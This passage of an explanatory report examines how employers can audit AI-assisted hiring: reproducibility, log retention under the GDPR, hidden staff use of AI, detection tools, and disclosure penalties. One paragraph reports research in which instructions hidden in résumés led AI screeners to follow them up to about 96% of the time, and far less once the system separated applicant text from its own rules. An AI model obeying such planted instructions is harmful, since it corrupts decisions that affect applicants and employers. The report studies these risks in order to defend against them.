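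The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, but 415 when just one of the eleven had to be repeatable, because the whole batch then used the slower calculations. Their alternative generates text in the normal way, recalculates short stretches under fixed conditions, and redoes the text from any point where the two disagree. The amount of extra computation depends mainly on how many requests must be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026), which instead controls batch size, reports 15 to 324% more output than methods like the one from Thinking Machines. The slowdown is thus becoming small enough for repeatable answers to be practical in uses such as hiring, where an employer might have to explain a result later.

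The operator has to switch on repeatable output before the original request. If an ordinary server generated the summary in March, a repeatable server in November will give the same answer every time, but that answer may not be the one the recruiter saw. Different chips or software versions can also change the result.

The model may have changed even if its name in the log has not. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may alter the model, software or hardware behind a service they advertise as a fixed version, and outsiders rarely monitor this. The paper's method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to tokens and can detect even a single step of additional training. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supplied those probabilities. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large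 Language Models* (2026) also notes that provider updates may prevent exact repetition even with the same model identifier. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers change answers through undocumented settings and default system prompts, and that a dishonest one could send some requests to a cheaper model.

Providers eventually retire old models, and customers can then no longer use them. An employer can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that define it, and keeping a copy. To reproduce the answer, the employer would also need the serving software, the settings and the March version of every document the assistant consulted, such as the job description that changed in May. The summary is much easier to keep and takes up less than a kilobyte.

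### Testing many cases

A reviewer who can't recover a particular answer may still be able to find out how the assistant tends to behave, such as how often its summaries leave out experience that appears on page two. The exact wording of each summary doesn't matter for this purpose.

Researchers have developed suitable methods for testing résumé screening. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) constructs cases in which the better candidate is known in advance. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changes only how a résumé presents the same qualifications and counts how often the ranking of two candidates flips. The reviewer could write 100 CVs with night-shift experience on page two, move it to page one in a second set, and compare the assistant's summaries. If the assistant omits the experience 40 times in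 the first set and three times in the second, the placement of the experience affects whether the assistant mentions it.

Finding no omissions would be less conclusive. If the true omission rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing none in 100 independent trials. At that rate, 200 applications would produce about six faulty summaries.

Roy and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind, with 210 résumés, 14 jobs and four models. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than a simple pass or fail, and when a model compared two candidates, their order affected its choice. The researchers also hid instructions to the screener in résumés. In the worst case, models followed about 96% of these instructions, but they followed fewer than 6% once the system clearly separated applicants' text from its own rules and permissions. Such results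 depend on the whole configuration, including its prompts, so the reviewer would need the system prompt that the warehouse company used in March.

A test can provide evidence about whether the assistant caused the omission, but it cannot establish what the assistant wrote about this man. The test would also use the version available in November, which may no longer have the fault. If the company kept all 200 CVs and summaries, the reviewer could count the omissions without running any model, but the company would then be holding personal data about 188 people it rejected.

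### Deletion

Those CVs contain names, addresses and employment histories, and the assistant's log may hold a second copy. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, though other laws set minimum periods for some records. An employer has to decide how long to keep these records before it knows which of the 200 applicants will complain.

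Mismatched retention periods can also make the record harder to check. If the company keeps the assistant's conversations for a year but deletes rejected applicants' CVs after six months, the reviewer may have the assistant's summary of a CV but no CV to compare it with. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the retention policy in the audit trail. A reviewer could then tell whether a missing CV was deleted on schedule or disappeared early.

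Several chatbots have a temporary chat mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's visible history. The provider may still keep a copy for a time, and whether the employer can access it depends on the product and the contract. An empty history therefore does not prove that the recruiter had no conversation, or that a conversation cannot be retrieved.

One compromise is to delete the text and keep its hash. If the applicant still has the exact file he submitted, a reviewer can compare its hash with the stored one to confirm that the company received that file, including page two. This doesn't help with the summary, because the applicant never had a copy of it.

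Bindschaedler and colleagues instead keep the text outside the chain and encrypt each event with its own key. A reviewer can get the key to one man's entries without reading about the other 199 applicants, and the company can make text unreadable by destroying keys. Because a shared key for each batch can regenerate the individual keys, the company must also destroy or replace the batch key to erase one applicant's entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, which may depend on whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

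Once the key is gone, the chain can show that an entry existed, but nobody can read it. The company could keep the full text for as long as it expects complaints and only the hashes after that. If it had kept the text for only six months, it would have destroyed the man's summary two months before he complained.

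## AI use that the employer's logs miss or distort

Keeping logs longer doesn't help if the recruiter used a chatbot on her private account, because the summary never reached the company's systems. Such cases don't appear in the logs, so most estimates of how common they are come from asking people.

### How many people use AI out of sight

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, is by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI and helped to fund the work. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They matched the samples to the adult population by age, gender and region.

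Of these people, 32,352 had jobs, and only they answered the questions about work. Some news reports overstated this number; HR Grapevine (2025), for example, wrote of "over 48,000 workers". The figures on concealment cover even fewer people, because they describe employees who use AI at work, and 27% of employees never do.

Two figures for hidden AI use at work are in circulation, 57% and 61%. Gillespie and Lockey's *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns* reports that, in answer to separate questions, 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. The full report combines these under "non-transparent use" and gives 57%, which is presumably some kind of average. It can't be the share who did at least one of the two things, which would be at least 61%, or the share who did both, which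 would be at most 55%. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* states that 57% "hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own", which the separate answers rule out.

The 61% is the better measure of concealment, but it includes 19% who hid their AI use only rarely. Someone who once left AI out of a conversation with her boss counts the same as someone who hides her AI use every day. Among all employees, including those who never use AI, the share is about 45%.

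The survey's measure of undisclosed use covers more than shadow AI, because it includes people who didn't disclose that they used the company's own assistant. The survey measures shadow AI less directly. Among employees who use AI, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer (they could choose both), and 44% had broken their employer's policies. Free tools weren't necessarily forbidden, since 41% of employees said their organisation had no policy on generative AI and 19% didn't know whether it had one.

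Among employees who use AI, those whose employer banned generative AI were the most likely to have put company information or copyrighted material into a public tool (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy). Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may be ineffective. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because employees who obey a ban are mostly not counted as AI users, while those who break it are.

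Newer surveys are smaller, and companies with products to sell paid for some of them. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers one by BlackFog, a security company. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a poll on the survey platform Pollfish, and MarketingProfs describes one by the news site Cybernews.

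| Survey | Who answered, and when | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved |
| Lenovo (vendor) | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Up to one-third used AI without oversight from the IT department |
| BlackFog (vendor) | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, published January 2026 | 49% used tools their employer had not approved |
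| Pollfish poll | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | 76% used AI tools they had found for themselves |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. In the Pollfish poll, 52% said their employer provided no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of the 76% may have broken no rule. Unapproved use also isn't always secret. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of those who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A reviewer who finds an empty log might therefore learn more by asking the recruiter's manager.

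Interviews with managers also suggest that shadow AI is common. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, spoke to senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations reported shadow AI, and the exception credited early, comprehensive blocking. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it.

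People are more likely to report misuse by others than their own. In the Melbourne survey, 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of other employees doing so. Some of the gap may come from reluctance to admit misuse, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that even anonymous answers may understate the problem. But many colleagues can notice the same person's misuse, so the gap doesn't measure how much people under-report.

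The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes an apparent double standard in a July 2026 survey of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models. In that survey, 46% would not reveal AI's role in their own work, and 54% thought other people should. Because these shares add up to 100%, the people who would hide their own AI use may not have been the ones who thought others should reveal theirs.

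Employees have several reasons to hide their AI use. Nearly a third of workers surveyed by the software company Ivanti hid it from their employer, according to Fortune (2025). The most common reason was a "secret advantage" over colleagues (36%), and 30% feared losing their jobs. Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust, researchers reported in The Conversation (2025). For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers, none of whose employers explicitly prohibited AI. Some saw the ability to remove all signs of AI from a text as proof of professional expertise, so a ban is not the only reason people hide AI use.

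### What traces unapproved tools leave

If the assistant's log is empty, the company can look for traces of AI use elsewhere. Many of the Australian organisations used security software that monitors for connections to AI services and for sensitive data leaving the company. One organisation's software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Another organisation found in its logs "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT".

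Network records can show that the recruiter's laptop contacted a chatbot at 10:12. They don't usually show which program made the connection, so an approved application and an employee's own script can look identical if they contact the same AI provider. Some monitoring products recognise only the services in their catalogue. Laptops are also off the company's network much of the time, and a model that runs on the laptop sends no traffic.

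An inventory of installed software can show that an AI product is on a laptop, but not whether anyone used it. It also misses a script of a few dozen lines, because it has no installer.

*Detecting Shadow AI*, from November 2026, tests whether software on the laptop can detect AI use better by combining several kinds of evidence. The researchers focused on AI agents and built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that scans a computer every hour. It checks which programs are running, what they are connected to, what is installed, how it is configured, and which programs Windows has recorded as having run. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files.

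The main difficulty is that ordinary software can behave just like an agent. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do some software installers. The researchers use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that is the same as the agent's but connects to a service that has nothing to do with AI. To tell the two apart, a detector has to know which service the program is connected to.

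They tested this on one laptop with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, three of which were twins. The agents contacted real AI services or stand-ins for them but performed no real work. In the main test, they ran everything five times and counted a detection if it occurred in most runs. Of two simple rules based only on behaviour, one caught nine agents and the other caught ten, but each also flagged four ordinary workloads, including all three twins. Agent Detector caught all 12 agents and flagged no ordinary workloads. In a second set of runs with administrator rights, it caught 11 agents.

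Those scores overstate the program's performance, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tests, and each scan began only seconds after the agent started. In a separate experiment, they scanned at random moments while an agent worked on and off, and the program reported the agent in 15 of 40 scans (38%). For some AI providers, the evidence linking a connection to the provider disappeared from the laptop within five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one connection open.

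A detection doesn't always mean a person was using AI. On the researchers' laptop, the program listed two background services of AI applications as active, although these services run whether or not anyone opens the applications.

| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | That a device contacted an AI service, and when | Which program and which task; use outside the network |
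| Alerts about sensitive data | That someone sent a protected file to an AI service | What the service returned |
| Installed software | That an AI product is on the device | Whether anyone used it |
| Running programs | That a program is in contact with an AI service now | What ran between scans |
| Settings and history | That someone set up a tool or ran it earlier | What the tool did |
| Company accounts | Who signed in, and when | Use of private accounts |

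Almost all of this concerns the first of the five questions, whether AI was used. Agent Detector would not have answered even that question in the recruiter's case, because it deliberately ignores browsers and leaves web chatbots to network monitoring. An alert might include the name of the file she uploaded. If she photographed the CV and used a chatbot on her own phone, the company would probably have no record of it.

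For that reason, several of the Australian interviewees preferred monitoring to blocking. One warned that a ban could push staff onto personal devices, where "we can't see it at all". The interviewees also reported no shadow agents, only people chatting with AI tools. There may have been none, but agents are harder to detect than web chatbots, and managers can report only what their organisation's tools or staff have noticed.

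### How much a partial log can say about errors

A company that knows its log is incomplete has to decide how well the logged cases represent the rest. Suppose its employees produce 1,000 documents with AI's help in a year, and the log covers 600 of them. Reviewers check all 600 and find serious errors in 18, or 3%.

The other 400 documents could all be free of serious errors, or every one of them could contain some. The overall error rate therefore lies somewhere between these limits:

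- lowest: 18 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8%
- highest: (18 + 400) ÷ 1,000 = 41.8%

In general, if the log covers a share *c* of the documents and a share *r* of the logged ones contain serious errors, the overall rate *R* satisfies

*cr* ≤ *R* ≤ *cr* + (1 − *c*)

The limits differ by 1 − *c*, the share of documents missing from the log, which here is 40 percentage points. Checking the 600 documents more carefully would not narrow this gap, and a company ten times the size with the same coverage would have the same gap.

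To report 3% as its overall rate, the company has to assume that serious errors are as common in the hidden documents as in the logged ones. If they were twice as common in the hidden documents, the overall rate would be 4.2%. If a fifth of the hidden documents had serious errors, it would be 9.8%. The company can't tell from the log which assumption is right.

The example also assumes the total is known. A real company would know about its 600 logged documents but would have to estimate the number of unlogged ones. If the true total were 1,500, the possible range would be 1.2% to 61.2%.

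An employer can work around this problem by checking a random sample of finished documents, whether or not the log links them to AI. This gives an estimate of the error rate across all the company's documents. It doesn't show how much AI contributed to the errors, but reviewers can find faulty work they would have missed by relying on the log.

### Avoiding the log and inflating it

The missing documents are unlikely to be random, because employees have some choice over what enters the log. In the Melbourne survey, 42% of employees in organisations that use AI said that AI tools had increased monitoring and surveillance at work. An employee who worries that a manager will read her prompts has a reason to ask a private chatbot her awkward questions instead. Some of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents described resistance to record-keeping, which also suggests that employees may keep some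 AI use out of the log.

This is indirect evidence that fear of monitoring drives people away from logged tools. Convenience may matter as much. In the Cybernews survey, only 33% said their employer's approved tools fully met their needs. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that shadow AI often began before the approved tools arrived and continued afterwards, partly out of habit.

Other employees avoid the company's AI by doing the work themselves. WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. In the month before the survey, 54% of workers had set the company's AI aside and done a task by hand, according to Fortune (2026). An empty log is accurate for that work, but it looks the same as the empty log of a colleague who used a private chatbot.

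Usage targets distort the log in the opposite direction, by inflating recorded use. Meta's token leaderboard gave its heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard" (Munis, 2026). Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder, and the top user consumed 281 billion tokens in 30 days. That is about 400 times the average and more than 100,000 tokens a second, so nobody could have read more than a tiny part of it.

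As at Meta and Amazon, developers at Microsoft and Salesforce used tokens needlessly because they treated the companies' usage metrics as targets, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Fortune links this habit to Uber exhausting its 2026 AI budget by July. At Amazon, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

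Inflated usage can make a log look more complete and the logged work look better. Suppose employees in the earlier example use the logged assistant to produce 400 more documents to meet a target, all of them trivial and free of serious errors. The log now covers 1,000 of 1,400 documents, so coverage rises from 60% to 71%. The error rate among logged documents falls from 3% to 1.8%, although the log still contains the same 18 faulty documents and the company still can't see the original 400 unlogged ones.

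### What the law allows an employer to watch

An employer could close some of these gaps by monitoring employees more closely, but privacy and labour law would then apply. On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court considered whether an employer monitors its staff when it lets them use ChatGPT through private accounts. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court ruled the employer isn't monitoring staff as long as it doesn't know who is using ChatGPT, when, how or to what extent.

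An employer in that position also can't tell a rejected applicant whether AI had any part in his case. Moving employees to company accounts with usage logs would give the employer that evidence. The ruling doesn't make such logs unlawful, but it depended on the employer's ignorance, so an employer that keeps them can no longer use the same argument.

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis to process data about its workers. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, this is usually the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, although public authorities need a different basis when performing their tasks. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Agent Detector requires users to acknowledge a notice, but their click confirms only that they received the information.

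The employer must also tell employees what data it collects, and collect only what the monitoring's purpose requires. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must first assess whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The researchers advise employers to assume that hourly scans of every laptop require such an assessment.

French law is stricter about introducing monitoring technology. Employers must tell employees about a device before using it to collect their personal information, and those with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council first. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. According to Microsoft's guidance, its AI-agent detection scans "run silently" and users receive no notification,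 so a French employer would have to inform its staff separately.

These rules make it easier to justify collecting the name of an AI tool than everything an employee typed into it. A reviewer needs the text to see what the recruiter asked and what answer she got. The employer may be able to justify keeping the text for hiring decisions, where applicants can later complain, without recording everything else employees ask an assistant.

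Even records without text can become intrusive. A detector that records every hour which AI tools are active gradually builds a timeline of each employee's AI use. *Detecting Shadow AI* therefore treats how long the records are kept and who may search them as part of the system's design. If the recruiter's manager can browse that timeline whenever he likes, she has another reason to use AI on her own phone instead.

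## How good is work done with undisclosed AI

Even if the recruiter summarised the applications on her own phone, her summaries may have been good. "Good" can mean three things. A summary is polished if it reads like the work of a careful professional, correct if it agrees with the CV and leaves out nothing that matters for the job, and checked if somebody compared it with the CV before relying on it. The summary that left out the man's six years of night shifts may have been polished, but a clumsy one that included them would have served him better. An unchecked summary can also be correct, but the recruiter would have had no way of knowing that it was.

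Much of the research on hidden AI use measures the quality of a piece of work by how people rate it. When raters have nothing to compare the work with, their ratings mostly reflect how polished it is.

### Two versions of the same brief

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at a large consulting firm that restricted the use of ChatGPT. They hired two master's students with consulting experience as junior analysts. The analysts wrote four research briefs without AI, each a pitch to a fictitious client, then revised all four with ChatGPT 3.5, using 138 prompts. The two versions of each brief were between six and eleven pages long.

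Yang and colleagues ran the experiment during training sessions on generative AI for the firm's mid-level managers in legal, audit and advisory roles. They randomly assigned 130 managers to two classrooms, but only 92 completed the experiment. Each manager read both versions of one or two briefs, in random order, rated their quality on a seven-point scale and estimated how many hours the analysts had spent on them. The survey stated which version the analysts had written with ChatGPT in one room and gave no source in the other.

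| | Not told the source (49 managers) | Told the source (43 managers) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the analysts used ChatGPT for the ChatGPT version | 78% | 84% |
| Thought they used it for the version without ChatGPT | 73% | 44% |
| Rating of the ChatGPT version, compared with the other | 0.39 points higher | 0.17 points higher, which could be chance |
| Estimated hours for the ChatGPT version, compared with the other | No clear difference | Roughly a quarter fewer |

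Managers who were not told the source could not tell which version the analysts had revised with ChatGPT. Most suspected ChatGPT in both, but they still preferred the revised version. The same two analysts wrote both versions, so a difference in skill between writers cannot explain the preference.

Press accounts disagree about which managers the 44% figure describes. Of the managers whom the survey told, truthfully, that the analysts had not used ChatGPT for that version, 44% were not convinced. The Irish Times' *It pays to use AI on the sly at work* reports this correctly, but HRreview's *Shadow adoption of AI ‘creates accountability challenges’ in consulting firms* applies the figure to managers who didn't know whether the analysts had used AI. The figures for that group were 78% and 73%. The press release from HEC Paris (2025), the business school behind the research, may have caused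 the confusion by introducing the 44% with the words "when AI use was disclosed".

The Irish Times also reports that managers lowered their ratings when they learned of the AI use, but the evidence for that is weaker. The ChatGPT version's advantage shrank from 0.39 points to 0.17, but the change was not statistically significant, so disclosure may have had no effect on ratings. Disclosure had a clearer effect on estimated hours. Managers who knew about ChatGPT thought the analysts had spent less time on that version, although it had taken more, because the analysts had written the original brief and then revised it.

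That design also makes it hard to tell how much of the higher rating was due to ChatGPT, because the ChatGPT version was a second draft and the analysts might have improved the briefs by revising them without AI. Yang and colleagues did not have the briefs checked for factual errors. ChatGPT 3.5 has also long been superseded, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about current models.

### Applicants who chose to hide it

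In that experiment, the researchers decided when the analysts used AI and whether managers knew about it. The preprint *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* instead let people choose. In its three studies, 1,678 applicants completed a small job application with incentives for doing well, and 477 evaluators took part. Mandatory disclosure substantially reduced visible AI use, but some applicants used AI in ways that avoided both detection and disclosure. HR professionals who did not know about the AI gave these hidden users' applications the highest ratings. As more people learned that AI improved applications but drew disapproval, the number who chose to hide their AI use nearly doubled.

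The high ratings do not show that hiding AI improves an application. People who expect their AI use to go undetected may be better writers, or more practised with AI, than those who disclose it or don't use it. Skilled people may also be more likely to hide their use, since some of Xia and colleagues' interviewees saw removing AI's traces as a mark of expertise.

Removing those traces is also different from checking the content. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a worker moving from manual labour into administration described editing AI-generated reports before sending them to colleagues by cutting filler, replacing words that sounded unnatural and sometimes considering adding a grammatical error to seem human. Such edits make a report slightly less polished without making it more correct.

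*When Hiding Hurts*, by contrast, argues that hiding AI use creates mental demands that motivation cannot overcome, and that these demands may impair the employee's performance. The two findings are compatible, because employees who hide their AI use could outperform other people and still do worse than they would have if they had disclosed it.

Evaluators can also infer less from polished writing than they used to. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains that a well-written application is informative only if producing it takes knowledge and effort, and generative AI greatly reduces how much of either is needed. According to Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4 to 9% in the study's experiments. The head of department has a similar problem with the recruiter's summaries, because good prose no longer suggests that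 she read the CVs closely.

### What people lose by disclosing

Employees have reason to expect that disclosing AI use will make others trust them less. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when the disclosure explained that a person had reviewed the output or that the AI had only proofread.

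Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. A usage log can have that effect if it reveals in November AI use that the recruiter concealed in March. The reviewer might then judge her summaries more harshly for the concealment, even if they are accurate.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why trust falls. They found that disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, the person less committed to the job, and the work less authentically their own. In one of their examples, a human resources manager admits to shortlisting candidates with ChatGPT, and her colleagues may feel that she has sidestepped her own judgement.

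Other researchers have found similar penalties. Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 people, according to their abstract, which infoDOCKET (2025) reproduces. People who used AI at work expected others to judge them less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" both for messages that people wrote with AI's help and for messages that AI wrote entirely. In an experiment by Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, 961 US workers assessed identical pieces of writing. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the creator if they knew that AI had helped.

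*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the experiments that found the largest gap, by Samuel Meyers and colleagues. Supervisors knew whether an employee had used AI and decided whether to trust the employee's report, but they did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had.

Not every study finds a penalty. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and AI use. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. But the engineers rated the same code higher when it was labeled as a senior engineer's work, which shows that labels could influence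 their ratings.

Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, which may explain the result. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent for using AI. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. However, Schilke and Reimann found that favourable attitudes to technology reduced the loss of trust but did not eliminate it. Butler and colleagues also placed the disclosure in the text accompanying the code and did not test how many reviewers noticed it.

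Disclosure can even help when readers already suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about AI use when none was disclosed. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trustworthiness.

Some evaluators are now AI systems. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the statement about AI use. The AI reviewers did not significantly change their ratings when the statement disclosed help with writing, code or research, but every reviewer gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work.

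In all the experiments that hold the work constant, a penalty for disclosing AI use is a judgement about the person or the method, so it cannot be evidence of worse work. Because the penalty affects who discloses, openly AI-assisted work is a poor guide to the quality of work done with undisclosed AI.

### When the evaluator can see the AI use

To measure correctness, researchers need tasks with known answers. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. Almog told the workers that an HR specialist's evaluation would help decide which 30% of them would be offered the same job again at double the pay.

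For one randomly chosen group of workers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For another, the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed an answer after the AI's recommendation. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist would be looking for whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so they had no obvious reason to avoid the AI.

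Workers still switched to the AI's answer less often when the specialist could see them do so, in 26.2% of cases compared with 30.5% when the specialist could not. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong track records did not help either.

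Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. When they learned that their public feedback would mention how much they had used AI, the share who wanted the feedback to emphasise confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. Their fear of being marked down was realistic. Almog later had returning workers evaluate one another and tied their pay to another worker's accuracy. These evaluators penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

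The AI was an approved part of everyone's job, so the experiment isolates the effect of letting an evaluator see who relied on it. It suggests that a usage log can make work less accurate if the manager who decides on promotions also reads the log. The result depends on the AI giving good advice, since reluctance to rely on a worse assistant could have prevented errors.

### Who checks the output

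Most evidence on whether employees check AI output is self-reported. In the University of Melbourne survey, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they made mistakes in their work because of AI. Since 61% had concealed their AI use, at least 27% (61 + 66 − 100) had both concealed it and relied on unevaluated output at some point, though not necessarily on the same piece of work.

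These percentages are shares of employees, not of documents, so they are not error rates. They also don't show how many mistakes the same employees would have made without AI, or whether those who hid their AI use checked its output less carefully than those who disclosed it. But they show that unchecked output is too common for a reviewer to assume the recruiter compared each summary with its CV.

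If the sender doesn't check AI-generated work, the recipient may have to. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). In their survey, 40% of US employees said they had received workslop in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025). Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop.

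BetterUp, which sells services to address the problem, reports the survey's sample inconsistently, as 1,150 desk workers in a methods note and 1,004 in an article. A more important weakness is that recipients were often guessing how their colleagues had produced the work. Most managers in Yang and colleagues' experiment suspected ChatGPT in briefs written without it, so some of the workslop was probably bad work done without AI. Recipients would also have overlooked AI-assisted work good enough to pass as a colleague's own.

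*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) gives a better idea of what recipients have to do. In this survey, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to someone else instead of eliminating it. Recipients had to verify claims, get through unnecessary text or redo the task. Disclosing AI use doesn't replace checking the work. One respondent complained about colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

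Sometimes nobody can check the AI's work. A project lead quoted in *The Fabricated Front* said that an AI note-taker recorded assigned tasks as unassigned and turned passing remarks into tasks. The paper points out that as fewer people attend meetings, fewer can challenge the AI's account. A colleague who wasn't there may see nothing wrong with the notes.

### Comparing hidden use with approved use

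None of this establishes whether unapproved AI use produces worse work than approved use. Comparing the two in an ordinary office would be misleading because different people choose them. Imagine that skilled recruiters make serious errors in 2% of summaries and less skilled ones in 10%, whichever tool they use. If 80% of the summaries written with hidden AI come from skilled recruiters, but only 20% of those written with approved AI do, the error rates are:

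- hidden use: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- approved use: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

Hidden AI use looks less than half as risky as disclosed use, although hiding it has no effect on anyone's work. If the less skilled recruiters had hidden their use instead, the figures would be reversed.

There is little evidence on the direction of this bias. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) found in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* that people's willingness to disclose AI use depended more on the norms around them than on pride in the work. This suggests that people do not hide AI use mainly when the result is poor. However, the survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks.

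Employees may also use undisclosed AI for different tasks than they use disclosed AI for, such as quick, low-stakes emails or difficult work they are embarrassed to need help with. The known cases are also biased toward bad work, because hidden AI use often comes to light only when something goes wrong, as when a lawyer files invented court citations.

A randomised experiment could settle the question for a particular task. Researchers could ask recruiters to summarise fictitious CVs containing important facts that a careless summary would miss, such as six years of night shifts on page two. They would tell the recruiters that the available chatbot was not approved for this work, but leave it accessible. When a recruiter opened it, the software would randomly show or withhold a notice that the chatbot was now approved. The comparison would then include only people willing to use unapproved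 AI, all doing the same task with the same tool. The recruiters would have to consent to recording beforehand and know that nobody would punish them.

To test whether the tool matters, a third group could receive approval to use the company's assistant instead. Researchers could also vary whether a manager sees the AI use, as Almog did, because approval and visibility often go together in real offices.

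The experiment would need to measure polish, correctness and checking separately. One set of graders would rate the writing without seeing the CVs. Another would compare each summary with its CV, without knowing which group the summary came from. The software would record whether the recruiter opened page two and what she changed in the chatbot's text.

It would also have to be fairly large. If serious errors occurred in 10% of summaries with approved use and 15% with unapproved use, the number of independent summaries needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference would be about

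7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

where 7.84 reflects that 80% chance and the usual 5% significance level. Summaries by the same recruiter tend to resemble one another, so ten from one person provide less information than one each from ten people. With ten summaries per recruiter and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 1,300 summaries from 130 recruiters. Almog's 450 workers would have been enough for three such groups, but here the researchers would have to recruit more, since only people who opened the unapproved chatbot would count.

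## Duties to keep records of AI-assisted decisions

Employment, financial and audit rules require employers to keep some records for a minimum period, and the EU's AI Act will do the same for the logs of certain AI systems. Many of these rules predate AI assistants, so it isn't always clear whether they apply to a summary like the one the recruiter read.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

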